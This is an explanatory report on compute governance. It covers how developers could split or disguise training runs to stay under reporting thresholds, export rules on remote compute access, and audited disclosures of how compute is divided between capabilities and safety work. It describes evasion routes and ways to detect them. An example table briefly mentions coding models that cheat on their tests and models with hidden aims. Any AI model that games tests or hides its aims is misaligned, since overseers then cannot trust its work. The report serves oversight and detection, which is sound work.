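If a reporting threshold applies to a single building or cluster, splitting the work can also remove the duty to report. Biden's executive order required owners to report clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more. Half that number could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two months at 40 per cent utilisation, so the government would have relied entirely on the developer to report such a run.

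### Structuring, from banks to clouds

An AI developer who wants to avoid regulation might train a model in stages with different providers, train copies in several places at once and combine them, or make the training look like some other kind of work. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls splitting or disguising computing jobs in this way "structuring", a term also used in banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people sometimes make several smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is an offence even if the money is honestly earned.

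The detection method Seferis and Fist propose uses records that cloud companies mostly keep already, such as the number of chips a customer reserves, how long the job runs and how much data enters and leaves. The provider first compares each job with three limits, on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. It labels a job "training" if it exceeds all three limits or the customer declares it as training, and "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two. The limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold because the method is meant to detect fragments of a training run. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest a limit of 10^24, and each third of the run in the example is 40 times larger than that.

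The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined operations or the combined speed exceeds a limit, an inspector takes a closer look. Disguising a job doesn't help much, because fake activity can only add to the resources the job uses.

The speed limit would cause many false alarms. Seferis and Fist want it set so low that a frontier training run below it would take at least three years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 2,700 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. A company that used this many chips only to serve customers would also exceed it. Seferis and Fist think the extra inspections are acceptable because so few companies can afford frontier training. But the leading developers each have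 the equivalent of 600,000 H100s or more, so the method would flag them permanently, and inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

Seferis and Fist base their case for the method on assumptions and did not test it on real jobs. They note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host such training and that these providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body. So far, such reporting happens only in part. The second step starts from the customer's identity, so it would treat two shell companies with the same owner as two customers unless somebody had already traced the ownership.

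Seferis and Fist acknowledged that the method fails when the separate parts of a run hardly need to communicate. The experiments they cited cut communication between sites about 500-fold, but used only four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist doubted that this would work at frontier scale.

### Training across many small sites

A simulation from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives more reason for concern. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled a developer who owns the chips and keeps every site too small to need registration. The limit for an unregistered site, equivalent to 16 H100s, comes from a proposed international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The simulation assumes that the sites communicate over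 ordinary broadband and that the developer has two years.

In a normal data centre, chips exchange their results after every training step. In the simulated runs, each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites average their changes. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites, but the copies drift apart, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a smaller model than is ideal for the amount of compute, which wastes more of it.

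The table shows the cheapest arrangement Rahman found for each of three thresholds. The target is the compute left after subtracting coordination losses. The last column also subtracts the loss from training too small a model.

| Target (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Operations the chips perform | Ordinary run that would produce an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (proposed agreement) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
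| 10^25 (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Low thresholds are much harder to enforce against this kind of evasion than high ones. At the lowest threshold, the developer loses only about a fifth of the work, while at the highest, the chips perform about twelve times as many operations as an efficient run in one place would need.

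Rahman's figures do not fully support the conclusion that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. The last run in the table is equivalent to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Rahman's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and is about a third of the estimate for GPT-5, from 2025. Rahman points out that the calculation undervalues models moderately smaller than the ideal, which developers often prefer because they cost less to run. But the last run trains its model on about 51 times the ideal amount of data, which is well beyond a moderate difference.

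The results for the largest runs are also the least certain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of California's threshold. More cautious assumptions about one of the methods nearly halve the estimated useful compute of a 2,000-site network.

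Rahman's two-year limit assumes that an international agreement has slowed AI progress, so that a slow secret run would still be worth finishing. At the present rate of progress, the same formula gives four and a half months, and the developer would need at least five times as many chips to do the same work in that time. Rahman accepts that the extra cost makes the method unattractive for now. For a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, filing it would probably cost less.

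Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold reduction in traffic would leave a recognisable pattern. Rahman finds that a site could take part in a run above 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second, below the speed of an average American home connection, and concludes that monitoring the internet for such runs is close to useless. The disagreement is partly about who is watching. A site sending 40 megabits per second all day would transfer about 430 gigabytes, and a cloud company could compare that volume with what it knows about the customer's job, while an internet provider would see only another encrypted stream. Rented chips are therefore easier to supervise than chips a developer owns and hasn't disclosed.

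### Registering clusters by speed and memory

Registration would deal with the second group by requiring owners to report their computing clusters to the authorities. According to Rahman, every registration threshold that governments or researchers have proposed measures only the cluster's speed. But a model also has to fit into the chips' memory, and some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. A group of A100s with the same combined speed as 16 H100s has about three times as much memory, so it can hold a larger model and loses less efficiency when it trains as part of a network.

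Rahman therefore recommends registering any cluster that has more computing speed than 16 H100s or more memory, meaning over 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory built into AI chips. In the simulation, this reduces the largest model that an unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A secret developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 run would cost about 50 per cent more.

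Requiring registration would make a distributed training run harder to hide, though not impossible, but the limit of 16 H100s is very low. At Rahman's price of $25,000 per chip, 16 H100s cost $400,000, which many universities and ordinary companies can afford. Rahman considers the burden low because a standard server with eight chips would stay below the limit. But a higher limit would lose much of the benefit. If clusters of up to 750 H100s could go unregistered, eleven of them could perform about 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, before any losses from the distance between them.

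Spreading a run over thousands of sites also takes more people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against companies and other private groups but of little use against governments, whose staff are out of reach of another country's law. Purchase records would also help, since $3.8 billion of hardware is hard to buy unnoticed in a market economy.

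### The American rule on rented compute

Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers. The department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but never finalised it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, instead uses licences to restrict chip exports to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" remotely to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer just below the rule's limit of about 750 H100s could perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10^26.

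Customer checks have to cover both direct and indirect ownership by companies from those countries, and the licence duty continues after the chips are sold. A data centre that already has its chips needs a licence if it later starts renting them to such a customer above the limit, as National Law Review explains. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that existing providers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that a supplier counts as knowing about a forbidden use if it is aware of a high probability of one.

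Lawyers differ on what happens when a data centre won't answer questions about its customers. National Law Review and Jones Day call this a warning sign, which the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Katten tells clients that the law will presume they know of a prohibited use. This stricter reading would do more to discourage silence, because under the milder one an exporter could look for reassurance elsewhere and still make the sale.

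The most important detail for split runs is which data centres count as linked. According to Katten, linked sites include those that share resources, balance their workloads or copy data as a single system. Capacity that a customer rents from unconnected companies might not count together. Even if it did, each supplier's duty depends on what it knows, and suppliers don't see each other's contracts.

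That weakness may not matter much at first, because the capacity is concentrated at a few sites. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents about a fifth of its AI compute abroad, and about a third of the compute it could use to train advanced models, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants. Officials can watch three large sites fairly easily, but the definition of "linked" would matter much more if the tenants moved to dozens of smaller ones.

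ChinaTalk also points to gaps in the rule's coverage. The rule doesn't currently apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, though the newsletter expects officials to clarify this. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance has obvious uses for recommender systems, so someone will have to check which of its rented chips run them.

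The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Anyone who challenged the rule in court could use this history to support their case.

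### Putting the parts together

The simplest remedy is to add up the compute used by affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement for chips depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, wherever the subsidiary is. A training threshold could follow this precedent and apply to the whole group's total. This would catch three subsidiaries that take turns training a model, but not three independent companies working under contract, so the law should count compute for each model as well as for each owner.

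Adding up affiliates requires knowing who they are, but a customer's name and billing address show only who pays, and the real user may be someone else. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company the Commerce Department blacklisted in November, bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent a large site in Malaysia. The new rule covers intermediaries that knowingly serve restricted companies. BIS had already set a similar condition in a January rule (Federal Register, 2026), which required buyers of certain licensed chips in China to screen their own users for unauthorised remote access.

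These checks rely on businesses that may lose money by doing them well. A data-centre company that earns two-thirds of its revenue from one tenant has little reason to ask that tenant difficult questions, and if it does, the tenant may move to a competitor that doesn't. Common rules for all providers reduce this problem, but someone other than the provider still has to test a sample of the answers.

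Reporting transfers of partly trained models would help regulators track runs that move from place to place. Continuing a run elsewhere requires a copy of the model, which takes up at least 400 gigabytes for a model with 200 billion parameters at 16-bit precision. A regulator could require a record of the compute used so far to accompany each copy that moves to another provider, company or country, and each new provider would add the compute it supplied. This would help honest developers who might otherwise lose count, and dishonest ones would have to omit or falsify a specific document. If several sites exchange updates continually during a run, a single notice covering the whole arrangement would be more practical.

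The provider couldn't easily verify the record. Seferis and Fist note that cloud companies don't collect their customers' code or data, for privacy reasons. They cite an estimate that it would take two to four years to build chips that can prove facts about a job without exposing it. The US has also just lost a possible legal basis for tracking transfers abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule included an export control on model weights. The government never enforced that control, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed it.

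Someone has to compare these records to detect a split run. Seferis and Fist propose that providers identify customers to a central body by code instead of by name. Every provider would have to use the same code for the same customer so that the body could add up that customer's compute. In the example at the start of this section, it would receive three reports of 4 × 10^25 operations and calculate a total of 1.2 × 10^26. That total would justify questioning the developer but wouldn't prove a violation, since the three jobs could belong to three different models.

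Sharing is harder between countries, and Seferis and Fist regard politics as the main obstacle. A foreign regulator would want to know how the recipient protects the data, and a government that suspects its rivals of espionage may not want to send it at all. The European Commission and the United States could start with less, for example by telling each other which developers have passed a threshold without sharing details of any run. But since President Trump revoked the executive order, the United States has no mandatory federal register of large training runs for the Commission to compare with its own.

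## How can a breakdown of compute by purpose mislead, and can auditors correct it?

A developer's total compute does not show how fast it is building its next model, because a company with a million chips could use most of them to serve customers or most of them to develop a successor. In 2026, people worried about the pace of AI began asking for a breakdown by use, called the compute allocation. This breakdown is easier to distort than a total because each share depends on somebody's judgement about what a job was for.

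### Why the allocation bears on speed

Developers improve their methods by trying ideas and keeping the ones that work. Researchers, human or AI, think of the ideas and write the code, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

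With labour unchanged, quadrupling R&D compute makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. The exponents are modelling choices, but Tadepalli argues that his main conclusion doesn't depend on them.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a stronger result. It measures progress by the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, and assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that use compute. Under that assumption, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper concedes that its assumption is contestable, because it excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Anthropic's most extreme scenario, as The Decoder reports it, is a milder version in which AI systems fully automate their own improvement and only compute limits the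 pace.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to an AP report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli objects that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, and that the extra chips account for part of the acceleration. His correction reduces AI's share to below half, which he takes as a reason to restrict R&D compute.

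Tadepalli is applying a model from outside, so his correction is less certain than his general point. Better data would help, but *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### What Anthropic published in September

Anthropic made one such release, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slower pace. It covers how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute.

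The compute figures cover one week, 13 to 20 July. About 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, which Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes as including alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Alignment research tries to make models behave as people intend, and interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside them. The safety share was about 12 per cent in the research that AI agents carried out.

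Anthropic calls both figures conservative. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of safety effort because some safety research depends more on human expertise, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. That warning is fair, since ten people studying a model's reasoning may use less compute in a year than one training run uses in an hour.

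Safety work's 6 per cent is a share of research compute, so its share of all Anthropic's compute must be smaller. Tom's Hardware gives a minimum of about 66 per cent of the total for research and internal use together. If research alone took that much, safety work took very roughly 4 per cent of the total.

A single week can also be unrepresentative. If a company's safety teams always use 60,000 chips, they have 6 per cent of the research chips in a week when research uses a million. If a large training run ends and research drops to 600,000 chips, the safety share rises to 10 per cent, although the safety teams have gained no chips. A company that chooses its own week could pick a flattering one, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did.

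Even simple figures can be distorted when news outlets repeat them. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The figures actually covered only research compute, and they counted all safety research, of which monitoring is one branch. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12 per cent to be the share of research compute used by AI-driven research, whereas Soni, Infobae and Business Today all give it as the safety share within AI-driven research. A company could prevent most of this confusion by stating next to every percentage what it is a percentage of.

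Percentages also hide growth. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent only $433 million on compute in 2023. A company whose compute spending quadruples in a year could halve the share it gives to capabilities research and still spend twice as much on it. Readers therefore need the total spending as well as the shares.

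The figures are currently Anthropic's own, though the company plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. It says it would expect the figures to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace.

### From a log of jobs to a published breakdown

On 10 November, Lifland published his proposal for regular, audited breakdowns, which he calls verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). A week later, his colleagues Dean and Larsen published a design. All three work at the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its forecasts about AI. They want companies to slow down, and they see VCAD as the first step.

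A company would start with the job-by-job log. Each research job's entry would list its owner, code and datasets, and would link to any AI agent that started the job and any further jobs or agents that the job started. These links matter because an agent can launch hundreds of experiments that no person ordered individually. For customer use, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results later feed into training. It would also include the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data.

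Converting the log to H100-equivalents can change the breakdown even when the log is perfect. Suppose a company serves customers on 100,000 H100s and does capabilities research on 40,000 newer chips. Research gets 50 per cent of its compute if it counts each new chip as 2.5 H100s, but 37.5 per cent if it counts each as 1.5. Both ratios could be defensible, so Dean and Larsen want the company to publish the ratios it used.

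Next, AI systems and people would together sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of models that supports these activities. The company would also estimate its idle compute, meaning spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in use.

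Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one from a company going at full speed and one from a company that has deliberately slowed down.

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
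| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

In the first column, other R&D makes up 4 of the 68 percentage points for research, or about 6 per cent, which matches Anthropic's safety figure.

The company would publish this breakdown, for example every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. At first the disclosure could form part of the safety framework that California requires. Dean and Larsen want it moved into financial filings, or put under a regulation with real penalties, as soon as possible.

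An outside auditor would check all this before readers relied on it. Lifland would have the auditor confirm both that the compute it can see is allocated as claimed and that there is no other compute. He considers verification more important than publication, so a government could use the system even if the public never saw the shares.

### Work that leaves the company's chips

A log can be complete and accurate and still miss research that benefits the company, if the research runs on somebody else's chips. Dean and Larsen list this among the attacks that worry them most, and Lifland gives the example of a developer using another company's released model for its own AI research. The developer pays for access, the other company records ordinary customer use, and neither counts the work as capabilities R&D.

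Suppose a developer runs the equivalent of a million H100s and has promised to use no more than 15 per cent of them, or 150,000, for capabilities. It hires a contractor to generate training data and run experiments on another 50,000. A third more compute now goes into its next model, but its disclosure still shows 15 per cent, and an auditor who examined every line of the developer's log would find nothing wrong.

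This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A research team that has used up its internal quota will naturally look at what it can buy outside, and a manager may approve the purchase because the contractor is good at the work. Dean and Larsen call this Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes less reliable once it is used as a target. They propose that the report state explicitly that the company does no capabilities work on outside compute. Hiding such work would then require a false statement rather than an omission, and executives have more reason to fear making a false statement. An auditor would need invoices and contracts to check the claim.

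A company's staff could also do research through an ordinary customer account, and the log would record it as external use. This would be even harder to check if the company didn't keep the account's transcripts, because the auditor could see how many tokens the account used but not their content.

### Capabilities work under another name

The other weakness Dean and Larsen single out is that capabilities work can be mislabelled, again without anyone lying. When research makes a model both safer and more useful, the person labelling it can sincerely emphasise either effect. These invented jobs show how safety and capabilities work overlap.

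| Job | Effect on safety | Possible effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Training a coding model not to cheat on its tests | The model deceives its users less | More of its code works |
| Building a monitor for AI research agents | The company catches misbehaviour sooner | The company can run more agents with fewer supervisors |
| Studying how a model represents facts internally | Researchers may detect hidden aims | They may find a more efficient way to train it |
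| Testing whether a model could help to make a weapon | The company learns what precautions it needs | Little, unless the test questions become training material |

Anthropic's method and VCAD would sort these jobs differently. Anthropic counts a job as capability work if it serves both purposes equally, so a job that mainly serves safety can count as safety even if it also improves the product. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities. Anthropic's estimate is conservative by its own rule, but if half the compute behind its 6 per cent also made its models a little more capable, Dean and Larsen's stricter rule would cut the figure to 3 per cent.

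The strict rule is hard to exploit, but under a cap, a safety project with some commercial benefit would have to compete for chips with ordinary capabilities research, and would probably often lose. Dean and Larsen aren't entirely consistent about how strict the rule should be, since they also define non-capabilities R&D as work with "minimal" effects on capabilities. They admit that the category is hard to define precisely, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains from work classified as non-capabilities R&D. This seems the right test for an auditor, who can check how much a project improved the next model without having to determine what its researchers intended.

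Someone still has to apply the test to a huge number of jobs. Dean and Larsen expect AI to do part of the sorting. Business Today notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. If a developer's model labels jobs that the developer's agents launched, the same blind spot could affect both the jobs and the labels. An auditor could have people, or another company's model, repeat part of the sorting.

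### Why a cap makes small errors matter

Mislabelling compute does limited harm when the figure only informs the public, but a cap gives developers more reason to mislabel and makes mislabelling more harmful. Dean and Larsen suggest a 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very fast AI self-improvement) by a year. In their post announcing the plan, they say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

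If a company under that cap mislabels a tenth of the remaining 85 per cent, another 8.5 percentage points of its compute go to capabilities and the true share is 23.5 per cent. In general, if the company reports a share c and mislabels a fraction m of everything else,

true share = c + m × (1 − c)

The table shows how the same mistake, with m at 10 per cent, grows in importance as the reported share falls.

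| Reported capabilities share | True share | Excess over the reported amount |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 69.4% | 5% |
| 40% | 46% | 15% |
| 15% | 23.5% | 57% |
| 10% | 19% | 90% |

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on software progress. With labour unchanged, a company that honestly cut its R&D compute from 66 to 15 per cent of the total would progress at about 51 per cent of its former speed. If mislabelling kept the true share at 23.5 per cent, the company would progress at about 63 per cent of its former speed, recovering roughly a quarter of the loss. The honest cut would probably slow the company more than estimated here, because it would also leave fewer chips for the AI agents that supply much of the labour.

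The 8.5 points would be easier to hide in a large category than in a small one. In Dean and Larsen's slowed-down company, non-capabilities R&D takes 11 per cent of compute, so about three-quarters of that category would have to be mislabelled, and an auditor who read the project descriptions ought to notice. Customer service takes 51 per cent, so mislabelling a sixth of it would be enough. Under a tight cap, the auditor should therefore look hardest at large categories that aren't usually considered research, such as customer service.

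Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. Nobody has carried out this kind of audit, so the estimate deserves much less trust than an error rate measured in practice. It also matters what the 6 per cent is a percentage of. If a company reports using 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities, the true share could be 21 per cent if the error is 6 per cent of all its compute, but no more than about 16 per cent if the error is 6 per cent of the capabilities figure. A regulator setting a cap would want the second kind of guarantee, and could set the cap lower if it could only get the first.

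Growth in total compute would weaken a cap on the share used for capabilities, even if every label were accurate. With total compute fixed, cutting that share from 66 to 15 per cent reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4. If total compute then grew fourfold a year, the rate You found for Anthropic's spending, capabilities compute would return to its original level in about 13 months. A cap on the share therefore slows capabilities work for long only if somebody tightens it or also limits total compute.

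### What an auditor can see and what it can publish

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how an audit inside a frontier developer would go, though METR was assessing the speed of research, not compute allocation. It saw sensitive data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, but METR was entitled to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

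According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, but METR could freely share its main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap.

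The reason is plausible, and it would apply to an allocation audit too, since competitors would like to read the project descriptions. An auditor could confirm the percentages while keeping the projects secret, but readers would then have to trust its judgement on borderline cases. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations, so even an auditor with full access would have to use judgement. It therefore matters who appoints and pays the auditor.

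Access would not expose every false label either. But Dean and Larsen expect legal liability to help against staff who deceive their leadership, because a chief executive who risked punishment for a false disclosure would want an internal check beforehand.

### The temptation to look safe

A developer that wants to reassure the public has a reason to exaggerate the share of its compute that goes to safety research. It can do so by relabelling a capabilities project as safety research, which also lowers its reported capabilities share. A developer that wants to understate its capabilities work therefore has a reason to make the same false entry.

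The AI industry's best-known figure for safety's share of compute is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023. It said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to a new "Superalignment" team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received what OpenAI promised. Outsiders could not check this because there was no public, audited record of the team's allocation.

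The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20 per cent applied to a fixed amount of compute and not to OpenAI's future compute. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute, the amount it uses in the first year, and promises 20 units to safety over four years. If its compute then triples annually, about the rate at which You finds that OpenAI's spending has grown, it will use 4,000 units over the four years. It could keep its promise by giving safety 0.5 per cent of that total.

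Even a current and accurate breakdown leaves room for choice. From the full-speed disclosure in the earlier table, a company could advertise any of these safety shares:

- 4 per cent, if it divides non-capabilities R&D by all its compute
- 6 per cent, if it divides the same work by research compute only
- 8 per cent, if it adds the classifiers that check for misuse and divides by all its compute
- 11 per cent, if it adds the classifiers and divides by research and classifiers together

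Without lying, a company that moved from the first definition to the last would appear to have nearly tripled its safety work. A company could also raise its share by wasting compute, for example by running safety tests on a larger model than they need. An auditor would confirm the hours, but the extra compute would make nobody safer. A minimum safety share therefore seems a worse rule than a maximum capabilities share, because a company could get credit under the minimum for compute it wasted, whereas wasting compute under the maximum would only slow it down.

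### Limiting the use of new models instead

Some people who want a slower pace of AI development would rather control what a company does with a new model. Under an internal deployment delay, a developer could not use a new model in its own research until, say, three months after training it. The delay would directly address recursive self-improvement by keeping each model from immediately helping to build the next. It would also give testers time to find problems before the developer uses the model to run thousands of research agents. Auditors would only need to check which model a job used and when, which avoids most of the argument over what counts as safety research.

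Lifland replies that such a rule needs nearly the same verification. To confirm that nobody inside the company is using the restricted model, an auditor must know what is running on all the chips, including any the company hasn't declared. If the company has already released the model to customers, the auditor must also distinguish internal from external use and check that no outside user is doing the company's research for it. A delay would remove the need to classify research by its effect, but it would not solve the problem of outside compute.

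Another alternative is to require approval before large training runs, but Lifland's objection to this goes beyond verification. If a rule delays only the training runs, researchers will keep improving algorithms while they wait. These unused improvements, which he calls a "software overhang", could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when a run goes ahead. Other countries or companies could also steal them in the meantime.

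| Rule | What it restrains | What an auditor has to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities R&D | Experiments, research agents and training | The purpose of each job, and that no compute is missing | Mislabelled work |
| Delay before internal use | Research by the newest model | Which model each job used, and for whom | Experiments continue with older models |
| Approval of large training runs | The final step in building a model | That no unapproved run is under way | Software overhang |

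The choice between a cap and a delay depends partly on how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI labour caused, which METR and Tadepalli dispute. If it caused 80 per cent, a delay would remove much of the cause by keeping the newest model out of the research. If it caused less than half, a company with a delay but no cap could keep much of its speed by running more experiments. A cap limits both AI labour and experiments, because agents doing capabilities research use compute that counts towards it, but it relies on labelling compute by purpose, and those labels are much easier to dispute than the name of a model.

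*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes combining a hard cap on total R&D compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop against evasion. A single huge run is harder to disguise than many small experiments, so the backstop would put some limit on the damage from false labels. The tax would give companies a reason to mislabel work even far below the cap, though each false entry would gain them less.

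Proposals also differ on when a limit should begin. Lifland's examples include a constant cap of 10 per cent, regardless of risk test results. IFP would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set thresholds for them, then give companies incentives to move resources to other uses, such as serving customers. IFP's approach would interfere less with ordinary research. But a company would have to classify its compute before crossing a threshold, because an auditor can't confirm a shift away from risky research without knowing how much the company was doing before.

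## How can an auditor or a government check the totals?

An audit of how a company divides its compute starts from the company's own log of jobs, so someone has to verify that the entries are true and that none are missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into checking that the declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking for undeclared uses.

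An operator can describe a job falsely, or truthfully describe a job that breaks the rules. It can also run undeclared work, either on chips the auditor knows about or at a site the auditor doesn't know exists. The auditor needs different evidence for these cases. For example, it can repeat part of a training job to check whether the operator described the job truthfully, but that won't reveal a second data centre in another province.

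A determined cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. If the auditor would catch 95 per cent of violations on known chips but only 30 per cent at an unknown site, the cheat will build the unknown site and face a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Small violations of different kinds can also add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest designing each check to detect less than the dangerous amount, for example half of it.

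### Adding up the chip-hours

Auditors can use compute reconciliation to look for undeclared work on known chips. They multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period and subtract the chip-hours the operator has declared.

An operator with 100,000 H100s has 72 million GPU-hours available in a 720-hour month. If it declares 66 million, 6 million are unaccounted for. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the missing hours could have supplied about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just below the European threshold of 10^25, and a second month with the same gap would take the total well above it.

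Much of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because chips break down and wait between jobs. Dean and Larsen's invented companies both leave 7 per cent of their compute idle, and the same share here would explain 5 million of the 6 million hours. The auditor needs evidence that the chips were idle, such as repair records or power readings.

The larger the gap an auditor tolerates, the larger the run that could escape notice. For this operator, 1 per cent of the month's hours is about 10^24 FLOP. For a company with a million H100s, roughly the scale of the leading developers, it is 10^25 FLOP, so the hours left unexplained in one month could be enough to train a model above the European threshold. Reconciliation is therefore much better for checking a rule about the bulk of a company's compute, such as a cap on capabilities research, than for finding one run at the European threshold.

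The declared hours can also be too high. Suppose the operator reports a training job of 20 million GPU-hours at 30 per cent of the chips' top speed. If the same job could have run at 40 per cent, it needed only 15 million hours, and the operator could have used the other 5 million for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor look for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow and for chips that draw more power than the declared work requires. Both tests depend on a good estimate of how fast a job should run on given hardware, which the researchers list as an unsolved problem.

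### Drawing a sample

A large company's log may contain hundreds of thousands of jobs, too many to examine one by one. If a fraction p of the records is false, the probability that n records drawn at random include at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2 per cent of the records in a log are false, an auditor who checks 150 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is almost the same whether the log has 10,000 records or a million. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the auditor needs to check about 3,000 records for the same chance.

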